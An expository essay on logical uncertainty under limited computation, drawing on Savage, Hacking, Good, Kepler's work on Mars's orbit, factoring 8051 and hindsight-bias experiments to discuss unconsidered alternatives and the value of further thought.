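# Logical Uncertainty Under Limited Computation: Unconsidered Alternatives and the Choice Between Thinking and Acting

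## Uncertainty about what one could work out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth follows from what one already knows, but which one has not worked out. Every real reasoner has it, but standard probability theory does not allow for it. It also bears on the ordinary mistake of acting on the best option one has thought of when a few more minutes' thought would have produced a better one.

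*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output. The input might depend on a coin toss that she did not see, or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not done the calculation. She can work out the digit by reasoning alone, but she has to look to find out how the coin landed.

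The first kind is empirical uncertainty, which only new observation can remove, and the second is logical uncertainty. In practice people mostly have both, since they are unsure how the world is and what follows from that. Uncertainty counts as empirical only if the reasoner needs an observation to resolve it. She could look the digit up in a table, which is an observation, but her uncertainty is still logical because she could work the digit out without the table.

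### Degrees of belief over a list of hypotheses

Probability theory is used here as a theory of how strongly to believe things. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. It requires that no possibility has a negative credence, that the credences of all the possibilities sum to 1, and that the credence of any claim is the sum of the credences of the possibilities in which the claim is true.

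The usual defence of these conditions is an argument about betting. Suppose a person with credence 0.75 in some claim will pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. If she also has credence 0.30 in the claim's negation, she will pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is false. If she buys both at those prices, she spends $105 and gets back $100, so she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

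When evidence arrives, a Bayesian drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales the rest up until they sum to 1 again. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives the result:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The prior P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence, the likelihood P(E | H) is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and the posterior P(H | E) is the credence in the hypothesis after the evidence. To follow Bayes' rule is to adopt the posterior as one's new credence. The denominator P(E) depends on the list of hypotheses, because it is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis on the list.

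*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of what can go wrong. A food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella* with a paper strip. Her two hypotheses are that the kitchen takes the required precautions, which gives each dish a 1% chance of infection, and that it does not, which makes the chance 20%. All five strips come up positive. If the dishes are independent, this result has a probability of one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and about one in three thousand for the careless one. An inspector who began undecided between the two should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

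Then it occurs to her that the strips themselves may be contaminated, in which case every test would come up positive whatever was in the food. Her results would be certain under this hypothesis, so its likelihood is 3,125 times that of the careless kitchen. Contaminated strips are now the better explanation unless she would initially have thought them more than 3,125 times less likely than a careless kitchen. Her earlier calculation was correct for the two hypotheses she had listed, but it left out this one.

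The standard fix is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard debated this in a 1962 discussion that Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. Barnard objected that probabilities sum to 1 only if one has counted every possibility, and nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else". His example was the melting point of californium. A list of all temperatures seems to cover every answer, but the metal might turn to vapour without melting, or soften gradually as glass does. Savage thought the catch-all was workable if one could believe in good faith that it was rather improbable.

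Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". The question has no answer because "something else" does not describe any particular penny. Similarly, the inspector can add a catch-all to her list and give it a prior of 1%, but she cannot say how probable five positive strips would be if it were true. She therefore cannot use Bayes' theorem to calculate its probability after seeing the strips.

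Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, saw no difficulty. He held that a posterior is conditional on the truth being on the list, and that if somebody thinks of a new hypothesis tomorrow, one can add it. This is correct, and such conditional probabilities are useful for comparing the listed hypotheses with one another. But to decide whether to report the restaurant, the inspector needs the unconditional probability that the kitchen is careless, and the 99.9999% figure is only conditional. Egon Pearson remarked in the same discussion that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

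### Why the axioms require logical omniscience

A longer list would have helped the inspector. The person wondering about the digit of π already has a complete list, the digits 0 to 9, so the theory fails in her case for a different reason.

Suppose a claim A entails a claim B, so that B is true in every possibility in which A is true. The credence of B is the sum over all the possibilities in which B is true. These include all the possibilities in which A is true and perhaps some more, and the extra ones cannot count for less than zero. Therefore

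if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

This rule seems reasonable for ordinary claims, since nobody should be more confident that the thing in the hedge is a robin than that it is a bird. But it also requires certainty about every claim that has a proof. If B is such a claim, there is no possibility in which B is false, so every claim entails B, including the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of B, however long its proof is and whether or not anyone has found it. By the same reasoning, every claim that has a disproof gets probability 0.

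Logical omniscience is the idealisation that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Applied to the 87,653rd digit of π, it requires credence 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the other nine. A person who has not done the calculation would more naturally give each digit 10%. Those credences break the probability axioms, even though they are non-negative and sum to 1, because nine of the ten answers are contradictions and must have probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good method for reasoning about mathematics should still give 10% for late digits, assuming there is no quick way to guess them, and it is hard to see a better answer.

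The betting argument leads to the same conclusion as the axioms, and this counts against the betting argument. Suppose the digit is a 7. A person with credence 10% in each digit has credence 90% that it is not a 7, so she will pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is not a 7. She is certain to lose the $90. The bookmaker can guarantee this profit by doing a calculation that she has not done, without any inside information about the world. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that under the classical rules, a bookmaker can exploit anyone who is ignorant of a logical fact that the bookmaker knows.

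Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting argument, meant probability to cover such cases. In a 1974 preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that it makes no difference whether one is uncertain about the future, a forgotten past, or something that a computation would settle but for which one is unwilling or unable to make the effort. This seems right as a description of how uncertainty feels, but his own rules forbid uncertainty about anything a computation would settle.

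Bayes' rule describes how credences change when evidence comes in from outside. A reasoner who satisfies the axioms is already certain of the result of every calculation, so doing the calculation changes none of its credences. The theory therefore cannot represent learning by thinking or assign a value to it.

### Savage's remote digit of π

One can try to defend omniscience as an ideal by comparing it to arithmetic, which isn't wrong just because everyone makes mistakes in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes work that takes this view, treating omniscience as the correct standard and measuring how far people fall short of it.

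Savage himself had found the problem with that defence by 1967. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. If she wins $100 for naming the digit correctly, a blind guess is worth $10 on average. Computing the digit first guarantees the $100, which is $90 more, but if the computation would take $500 worth of her time, she should guess.

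So the person who guesses departs from the ideal through a sensible choice rather than weakness, having considered what it would cost to do as the theory requires. Her ignorance is unlike an arithmetical error because she is $410 better off for keeping it, whereas nobody benefits from making an arithmetical error on purpose. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

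Later authors have been more hopeful. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), a reprint of his 1967 answer to Savage, relaxes the requirements for consequences that a person has not yet drawn. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient betting strategy with limited risk can win unlimited amounts against a reasoner's probabilities.

Savage's complaint is part of a wider one about the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing that agent with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He later called this bounded rationality. A bounded reasoner is one with limited time, memory or computing steps. According to Hertwig and Kozyreva, Simon was objecting to a model that requires a decision maker to represent all the relevant future states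 of the world and, separately, to be logically omniscient. The inspector doesn't meet the first requirement, and Savage's bettor doesn't meet the second.

The two failures are more alike than they seem. The inspector would have to test the strips to find out whether they are contaminated. But she could have worked out beforehand, from what she knew about strips and contamination, that contaminated strips would turn every test positive, even though it was the surprising results from the five dishes that prompted the thought. Contaminated strips were an unconsidered alternative, meaning a hypothesis or option that the reasoner could have reached from what she had but has not generated. The catch-all also covers hypotheses that depend on observations or concepts the reasoner does not have, which no amount of thinking would produce.

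This leaves two questions. The first is why a reasoner would miss an alternative it could have thought of. The inspector was competent and attentive, and the missing hypothesis was not complicated, so "she did not think hard enough" is at best a partial answer. The second is how long a reasoner should keep looking for alternatives before it acts, since looking takes time and most searches for a flaw in one's test strips will find nothing.

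The second question is harder for the inspector than for the bettor. The bettor can work out that knowing the digit is worth $90 to her because she knows all ten possible answers and what each would be worth. Before the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she has to decide whether to keep thinking without knowing what she might think of.

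## How an alternative comes to be missing, and why it looks obvious afterwards

The food inspector and the person guessing a digit of π both lack the right answer, but they need different things to get it. A reasoner may also lack an answer because it doesn't have the concepts to state it, or because it has already considered the answer and wrongly rejected it.

In the example of the digit of π, the right answer is on the reasoner's list of candidates, but she hasn't worked out which one it is. If she could already write down the right answer as a candidate, and a known calculation would settle the question, she needs only more computation, although the answer may not be worth the computation it takes.

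The inspector knew what contamination was, but she had not listed contaminated strips as a possibility. If she can use that hypothesis as soon as she is told it, without being taught anything else, then she could have stated it herself and had not generated it. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016) point out that people come close to Bayesian reasoning when a task supplies the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to generate them. They suggest this is because people sample only a few hypotheses. More computation can fix the problem, but only if it goes into searching for hypotheses. The inspector could calculate her posterior more precisely and still be convinced that the kitchen was careless.

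Johannes Kepler, who published his first two laws of planetary motion in 1609, had a different difficulty with gravity. According to Holder (2011), in *Kepler's Differential Equations*, Kepler took from Aristotle the idea that a body moves in the direction of the force on it, at a speed proportional to that force. A planet left alone would therefore stay where it is, so something has to push it round its orbit. Kepler had also proposed that the moon causes the tides by attracting the sea, and Holder remarks that this kind of attraction is enough to explain how the planets move. But if somebody had told Kepler that the sun only pulls on Mars, his physics would have implied that Mars should fall into the sun. He could not have used the suggestion without first learning that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. Galileo published his measurements of falling bodies two years after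 Kepler's death, and Christiaan Huygens correctly described centrifugal force in 1673.

So a reasoner who lacks a concept needs a lesson rather than a single sentence. More computation with his existing concepts will not produce the hypothesis, at least not directly. In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that people build new concepts by making small, partly random changes to the ones they have and keeping the changes that work. This would tightly limit what a person can think of at any given moment, but a long enough series of changes could still reach concepts that start out far away. If they are right, the difference between a hypothesis that a reasoner has not generated and one that he cannot yet state is partly how many changes it would take to reach it. They argue largely by analogy with biological evolution, so this is a proposal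 and not a measured limit. In the case of gravity, people also had to do experiments, so computation alone was not enough.

The last way to lack an answer is to have rejected it by mistake, and Kepler is an example of this too. The test is to find a record that the reasoner considered the hypothesis, then check whether the reason for rejecting it was sound. Generating more candidates does not help much, because the search will usually skip whatever the reasoner has already ruled out, so the computation has to go into checking the rejection.

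### Kepler's ellipse

Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars from 1601 to 1605, using Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Tufts University, describes how he first tried a circle with the sun off centre, which put Mars out of place by about 8 minutes of arc in parts of the orbit (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). He then tried an egg-shaped oval, which gave errors of nearly the same size in the opposite direction. According to Holder, the oval lay twice as far inside the circle as it should have, and Kepler spent the whole of 1604 trying to save it, calculating by hand. He was right to give up the oval in the end, and the hypothesis he wrongly rejected was a different one.

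The errors suggested that the orbit should come in from the circle by half as much as the egg did, which is 429 parts in 100,000. Kepler wrote that he then noticed the number 1.00429 as the secant of an angle in his diagram. The Victorian historian of science Whewell quotes him as saying that such a coincidence of numbers roused him as if from sleep. It led Kepler to a rule for the distance r between Mars and the sun:

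r = 1 + e cos β

Here the radius of the original circle is 1, e is the distance of the sun from the centre, and β is an angle at the centre that increases as the planet goes round. Kepler pictured the planet swinging towards and away from the sun along the diameter of a much smaller circle, an epicycle, and called this motion libration. The rule agreed, to within measurement error, with the distances he had calculated from Tycho's observations.

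Locating a planet requires both its distance from the sun and a direction. Kepler marked off each distance so that the planet fell on the line from the centre of the circle at angle β. This produced a curve with puffed-out cheeks, which put Mars in the wrong places. He should have placed the planet on a line perpendicular to the long axis of the orbit, which would have given an exact ellipse. In *Chapter 58*, a translation of the part of his book about the mistake, Kepler admits that he blamed the correct distances for a fault in his own method. He dropped the libration and went back to ellipses, believing that this was a very different hypothesis, but then found that the two coincide.

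Holder gives a short proof in modern notation. Take an ellipse whose long axis has half-length 1, with the sun at a focus, a distance e from the centre. A planet on it lies e + cos β from the sun along the long axis and √(1 − e²) sin β across it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

r² = (e + cos β)² + (1 − e²) sin² β = 1 + 2e cos β + e² cos² β = (1 + e cos β)²

which is Kepler's distance rule. An ellipse therefore has exactly the distances that the libration required.

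Under the probability axioms, two hypotheses that entail each other must have the same probability. Kepler rejected the libration and then took up the ellipse, so he treated one hypothesis under two descriptions as two. The mistake did him less harm than it might have, because the next idea he tried happened to be the rejected one in another form.

It is hard to say how much time Kepler lost. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* warns that he wrote his book as if he were recounting his research in order. The historian James Voelkel later studied Kepler's manuscripts and found that he had reached his conclusions by a different path. Kepler's account is good evidence of what he thought his mistake had been, but not of when he made it or how long it lasted.

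### Why finding an answer can cost more than checking it

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, in that time. But he assumed the problem must have a clever solution and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. When he started dividing, he had too little time left.

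The clever solution is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), this gives 8051 = 83 × 97. Every student in the contest who had learned this identity knew enough to find the factors in a few seconds.

Dividing 8051 by the primes in order, starting with 2, reaches 83 at the 23rd attempt. Pierre de Fermat's method is to take whole numbers x upwards from the square root of 8051, subtract 8051 from x², and stop when the result is a square. It succeeds at the first attempt, x = 90. John Pollard's method uses a sequence of numbers that looks random. *A Taste of Modernity*, a section of an online number theory textbook, applies it to 8051. The sequence starts with 2, and each later number is found by squaring the previous one, adding 1 and taking the remainder after dividing by 8051. The next six numbers are 5, 26, 677, 7474, 2839 and 871. The difference between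 677 and 871 is 194, or 2 × 97, which shares the factor 97 with 8051.

All three methods use the same arithmetic facts and differ only in what they try first. None is always the quickest. The number 8049 is 3 × 2683, which trial division finds on its second attempt. Fermat's method tries every x from 90 to 1343, which takes 1,254 attempts. Pomerance notes that most numbers have a small factor and few have a factor near their square root, so Fermat's order of search is usually the worse choice.

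Checking the factors, however, takes one multiplication, whichever method found them. Someone who has to search also has to test the wrong candidates that come before the right one. If a lock has 10,000 combinations and gives no hint when a guess is close, testing one combination takes a moment, but finding the right one takes about 5,000 tests on average. It is easy to prove that no method does better for a lock like this.

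Most problems, unlike the lock, contain information that a good method can use. Fermat's method, for example, used the fact that 8051 is just below a square. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a precise version of the question of whether finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which somebody can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a method can solve within such a limit without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, so that finding is sometimes much harder than checking, but nobody has proved it.

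Even a proof that some problems in NP are hard would not show that factoring is hard. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor quickly. According to Pomerance, even the running times of some important existing methods are conjectures. He estimates about exp(√(2 log n log log n)) steps for a number n, assuming without proof that certain numbers in the calculation behave as if random. Forecasts based on known methods have also been badly wrong. In the 1970s a *Scientific American* column estimated that a particular 129-digit number would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years, but it had been factored by 1994 using Pomerance's method.

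Checking an alternative can also take a lot of computation. Kepler worked on an oval orbit for a year and spent most of that time calculating what it predicted.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads that 8051 is 90² − 7² can confirm it in seconds, and may then overestimate how quickly they would have found it themselves. Hindsight bias is psychologists' term for the general tendency to overestimate how predictable a known result was. Vohs (2012) describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event.

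*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Fischhoff gave students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Others first read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for most of these students the sentence was false. In one version, students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons across six versions, students who read that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability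 than students who weren't told an outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Some increase might be reasonable, because the fact that something happened is evidence that it was likely to happen. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher. When he asked students to guess what other people without the information had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. So most of the effect remained when the instructions gave students no reason to use the outcome.

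Later attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Another FORRT entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, reports that the same team repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and the pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024. The summaries of the two failures report the result in almost the same words, so the failures may not be independent.

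There is also some doubt about whether people are unable to correct for the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85%, then lowered this to 49.22% when asked for an estimate from the earlier point of view. This correction is about right, although people can lower a number on request without remembering what uncertainty felt like. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's memories of their own predictions shifted towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it was fell, so the different parts of the bias do not always occur together. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that the bias appears in a wide variety of settings and that warning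 people about it has no discernible effect.

Overall, the evidence supports a real hindsight bias whose size varies a lot with the method. It bears less directly on unconsidered alternatives, because Fischhoff listed the four possible outcomes for everyone. His experiments measure how knowing the answer changes the probability people assign to an outcome already on the list, not how hard it would have been to think of a missing one. The bias could well be larger for a missing outcome, since a person who has heard the answer no longer has to search for it. Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting from the entrance could have got lost.

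### Whether the reasoner could have found it

When we say that somebody should have seen an alternative, we assume that she could have. In the weakest sense, she could have if some finite calculation leads from the information she had to the answer. By that standard, anyone who can divide could have factored 2²⁵¹ − 1, a number with 76 digits. Pomerance quotes an estimate of about 10²⁰ years for doing this with conventional computers and older methods, though by 1984 a better method and a Cray computer needed only 32 hours. Criticism based on this standard isn't useful, because it would apply to everyone who ever lived.

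Adding a time limit makes less difference than one might expect. Some calculation would have factored 8051 within five minutes, because the contestant could have tried 83 first. But the same is true of every problem whose answer is quick to check, since one search always starts with the right guess, though choosing that search requires knowing the answer.

The question has a definite answer if we also fix the order of search. Someone who divides 8051 by each prime in turn, starting from 2, finds its factors if she has time for 23 divisions, but not if she has time for only 20. However, fixing exactly what she did and how long she had would excuse every failure, because then nobody could have found anything they missed.

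A more useful standard is whether a different order of search, with the same time, information and known methods, would have done better on average across problems that looked the same to the solver beforehand. Pomerance fails this test. By his own estimate, he could have finished the trial division if he had started it immediately, so he should have found the factors. This doesn't mean he should have seen the trick, since he had no way to know how long finding it would take.

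The cues available to the reasoner also matter, and people misjudge them in hindsight. In Fischhoff's experiment, the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won rated the importance of this detail at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 for students who knew no outcome. Similarly, once someone mentions contamination, five positive strips out of five look like an obvious sign of it. The inspector had no such sign until the results came in, but they were then a fairly good one, because they were very improbable under both of her hypotheses, even the one they favoured.

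One could measure how good a sign it was by copying Fischhoff's design, giving twenty other inspectors the five results and ten minutes, without mentioning contamination, and counting how many think of it. If eighteen do, the first inspector was careless. If only two do, she missed something most competent people would miss, and the remedy is probably a checklist rather than a reprimand. The answer is a proportion instead of a yes or no, and it depends on how long the inspectors have and what they can see.

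Nobody can run this experiment on Kepler, but the same considerations apply. Holder's proof makes the equivalence of the ellipse and the libration look like a few lines of work. Kepler's book contains no equations, and he had to argue in words and diagrams, so the equivalence was much harder for him to see than it is for a modern reader. But if he worked in the order his book describes, he already knew that his distances agreed with the observations when the positions came out wrong. That was a reason to suspect the step where he turned distances into positions, and he could have checked that step without new mathematics.

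## Probabilities for a reasoner who has not drawn every consequence

Savage doubted that probability theory could account for the time and effort of thinking without paradox. Hacking answered him in 1967 by keeping the axioms and changing what counts as possible. On his account, a reasoner has to respect only the logical connections she knows about.

This requires deciding what credences attach to. Many philosophers attach them to propositions, and on a common view two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. On that view Kepler's libration and his ellipse are one proposition, so the theory cannot represent him as believing one and rejecting the other. Hacking instead attaches credences to sentences in a personal language, which is roughly the set of sentences that the person understands and can have a view about. Kepler's two descriptions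 are different sentences, so they can have different credences. A personal language can grow, but the axioms describe a person with one language at one time.

A sentence is logically possible if no contradiction follows from it. It is personally possible for someone if she does not know that it is false. "8051 is prime" contradicts arithmetic, but it is personally possible for a contestant who has not yet found a factor.

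If people automatically knew everything that follows from what they know, personal possibility would be no looser than logical possibility. Hacking therefore adopts what he calls the examiner's view of knowledge. An examiner gives marks only for what a candidate can answer, even if other answers follow from what the candidate knows. On this view, someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the conclusion, yet not know q because she has never put the two premises together. The contestant may know that 8051 is 8100 − 49 and how to factor a difference of two squares, but he does not know that 8051 is composite until he connects them.

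The axioms then read as follows:

- No sentence has a negative probability.
- If she knows that p is true, P(p) = 1.
- If she knows that p and q cannot both be true, P(p or q) = P(p) + P(q).

The ordinary axioms apply the last two rules to every logical truth and every contradiction, whether or not anyone has recognized it as one. The rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A entails B also becomes weaker, because it now applies only once she knows that A entails B.

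### Betting against someone who knows no more

The betting argument seemed to require omniscience, so Hacking has to explain what was wrong with it. Suppose someone knows e but has not noticed that e implies h, and she gives h a probability of 0.6. She will buy or sell a $100 ticket on h for $60. If a bookmaker buys x tickets from her, he gains 40x dollars if h is true and loses 60x dollars if it is false, where a negative x means he sells her tickets instead. Unless x is zero, one of these results is a loss. A bookmaker who knows e but has also missed the implication cannot rule out either result, so he cannot be sure of winning.

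Then she proves that e implies h, and her probability for h rises to 1. Anyone who already had the proof could have bought tickets from her at $60 and been sure of making $40 on each, but only because they knew something she did not. In the revised argument, her credences are at fault only if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could be sure of winning.

The same reasoning works for several sentences at once. Let N be the result of a long calculation that nobody has done, and suppose she has these credences:

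- A, "N is even": 50%
- B, "N is a multiple of 3": 33%
- C, "N shares a factor greater than 1 with 6": 40%

C is true exactly when A or B is true. A bookmaker who has noticed this sells her a ticket on A for $50 and buys one on C from her for $40. He keeps the $10 difference and cannot lose, because whenever he has to pay out on A he also collects on C. If he had not noticed it, he would have to allow for the case where A is true and C is false, where he would lose $90.

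Before she sees the connection, all eight combinations of truth values for the three sentences are possible as far as she knows, and a bookmaker who has not seen it either cannot guarantee a win against her, whatever credences between 0 and 1 she holds. Once she sees it, she can rule out four of the eight. C must then be at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than the sum of their probabilities, so its probability must lie between 50% and 83%.

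De Finetti proved the general result that a set of credences avoids a guaranteed loss exactly when it is a weighted average of the combinations of truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) still treated as possible. The theorem gives the ordinary axioms if those are the logically possible combinations, and weaker axioms if they are the combinations that a particular person has not ruled out. The betting argument therefore supports omniscience only if we assume from the start that logically impossible cases don't matter, even to someone who cannot tell that they are impossible.

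However, this version is slightly stricter than the examiner's view. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, borrows an example from the logician Johan van Benthem, in which a waiter brings three dishes to a table of three. Once he knows who has the first two, he doesn't need to ask about the third. Of the six ways to distribute the dishes, the first answer leaves two possible and the second leaves one. If the waiter has ruled out the other five, the theorem requires him to be certain where the last dish goes. But on the examiner's view, a tired waiter could take in both answers and still not know, because he hasn't combined them.

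It seems best to admit that working with whole combinations brings back a little omniscience, since it assumes that people combine everything they have excluded. One could reply instead that he hasn't really ruled out the five arrangements until he notices that only one is left. That would save the theory, but the whole difficulty would then be in defining "ruled out".

### How credences should change when a consequence comes to light

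The restated axioms apply at a single time, and Hacking pointed out that the ordinary ones do too. The conditional probability P(h | e) is a ratio of credences that a person has now, and using it as her credence in h after she learns e requires a further assumption. The proof illustrates this, since it raised her P(h | e) from 0.6 to 1 although she knew e all along.

What she has learned is that a proof exists. Her credences can take account of this in advance if her language includes sentences about how her own search will turn out. Say she is about to spend an hour on the problem, and gives a 30% chance to proving h, 10% to disproving it and 60% to doing neither. Her current 0.6 has to be the average of what she would believe in the three cases:

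0.6 = (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) + (0.6 × P(h | neither))

This makes P(h | neither) equal to 0.5. An hour without a result should lower her credence in h, because she thought she was more likely to find a proof than a disproof.

If she plans to stay at 0.6 in that case, a bookmaker who knows only her plan can exploit her. Before the hour starts, he buys a $100 ticket on h from her for $50, and they agree to cancel the deal if she finds a proof or a disproof. He also sells her, for $3, a ticket that pays $5 if she finds neither. She considers both prices fair. If she finds neither, he sells her a $100 ticket on h for $60. The two tickets on h cancel out and leave him $10, and he loses $2 on the other ticket, so he is $8 ahead. If she does find a proof or a disproof, he keeps the $3. The philosopher David Lewis devised this kind of argument for evidence from observation, and it works equally well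 for the results of thinking.

The philosopher Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to explain a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity accounted for the difference, most people took this as strong support for the theory. But if Einstein was already certain of the observation, Bayes' rule gives it no power to raise his credence in anything. Garber's answer is that the news was the implication. Suppose a physicist who is certain of the observation has these credences:

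| | The theory implies the observation | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 15% | 5% |
| The theory is false | 25% | 55% |

Her credence in the theory is 20%. When she learns that the implication holds, she rules out the right-hand column, and her credence rises to 15/40, or 37.5%. This works only if "the theory implies the observation" is a sentence in her language with its own credence. If she only ruled out the case where the theory is true and the observation false, nothing would change, because she already gave that case no credence.

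### From personal to logical possibility

Hacking orders theories by how much they count as possible, and personal possibility is not the only alternative to Savage's theory. At one end, a sentence is possible if the person does not know it to be false. At the other end, where Savage's theory belongs, a sentence is possible if logic alone does not rule it out. The axioms become more demanding towards Savage's end, because a bookmaker has one fewer case to allow for each time a theory rules one out.

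Many possible requirements lie between these extremes. A theory could require people to draw every conclusion that follows in a single step from two things they know, which would deal with the tired waiter. Or it could require them to know every sentence that a truth table can prove. This second requirement falls well short of full omniscience but still demands far more than any person could do, because the table for n basic sentences has 2ⁿ rows. For 30 sentences that is more than a billion rows, and everyone has more than 30 beliefs.

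### Objections to Hacking's theory

One complaint is that the theory is too weak, because it lets someone who knows nothing about how A, B and C are related give them any credences she likes. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci made a version of this complaint in 2018. He argued that any sentence might be false for all somebody knows, so a rule requiring certainty only about what one knows has no force.

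Hacking answers that the ordinary axioms still apply wherever a person knows the relevant logic. For a coin tossed twenty times, everyone can see which results exclude which, so the axioms hold in the cases where people mostly use probability. This also answers Dogramaci's version. For each sentence there may be somebody who need not be certain of it, but that does not mean anyone may be uncertain of everything. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times, but in a moment of confusion gives it a probability of 50%, breaks the rule.

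The reply succeeds against the charge that the theory is empty, but it is less convincing against the objection by the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper that the theory leaves out what people are able to infer. These axioms do not distinguish a person who has not noticed a one-line consequence from one who has not found a two-hundred-page proof, though we would expect much more from the first.

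The part of Hacking's defence that answers the Dutch book objection seems correct. The objection is that a better logician can still take the reasoner's money, but losing to a bookmaker who knows more does not prove that anything was wrong with her credences. She can lose in the same way to someone who has already seen the result of a horse race, and nobody thinks that her credences about the race were irrational.

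Unlike the other bookmaker, the logician needs no inside information, only more time to think, so anyone who thinks for longer could exploit the reasoner, including her own later self. This gives her a practical reason to think before she bets large sums with strangers. But it makes her present credences inconsistent only if people should already believe whatever they would believe after more thought, which is the requirement in dispute.

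Laziness is harder to deal with, because someone who never works anything out has many personal possibilities and few constraints. She satisfies the axioms easily, and each conclusion she draws adds another constraint. Hacking replies that not thinking is itself a choice, which we can criticise by weighing the time and effort of thinking against its expected benefit, and he uses I. J. Good's theorem about free information to show how. This correctly blames the choice not to think. A pharmacist who doesn't check a dosage calculation is to blame because checking takes little effort and an error could kill someone, and she would be less to blame for skipping the same sum in a puzzle. Hacking's reply also explains why omniscience looks like an ideal, since a reasoner who could think without spending time or effort would have no excuse for skipping any of it.

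However, the reply has us judge a person by her own estimate of what thinking would gain. Someone convinced that further thought never changes her mind will estimate its value at zero, and the theory gives us little basis for criticizing her if she has always been too lazy to find out otherwise. The reply also does little to resolve the food inspector's case, because she had no credence in contaminated strips to calculate with until she thought of them.

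### Good's dynamic probability

Good, a British statistician, used the term "dynamic probability", and earlier "evolving probability", for a probability that changes as a result of thinking alone. One of his main examples was chess. The rules determine whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, so an omniscient reasoner would give each result a probability of 0 or 1. A real player might give White a 60% chance of winning, then spot a forced checkmate four moves deep and raise the probability to nearly 100%, even though the position has not changed.

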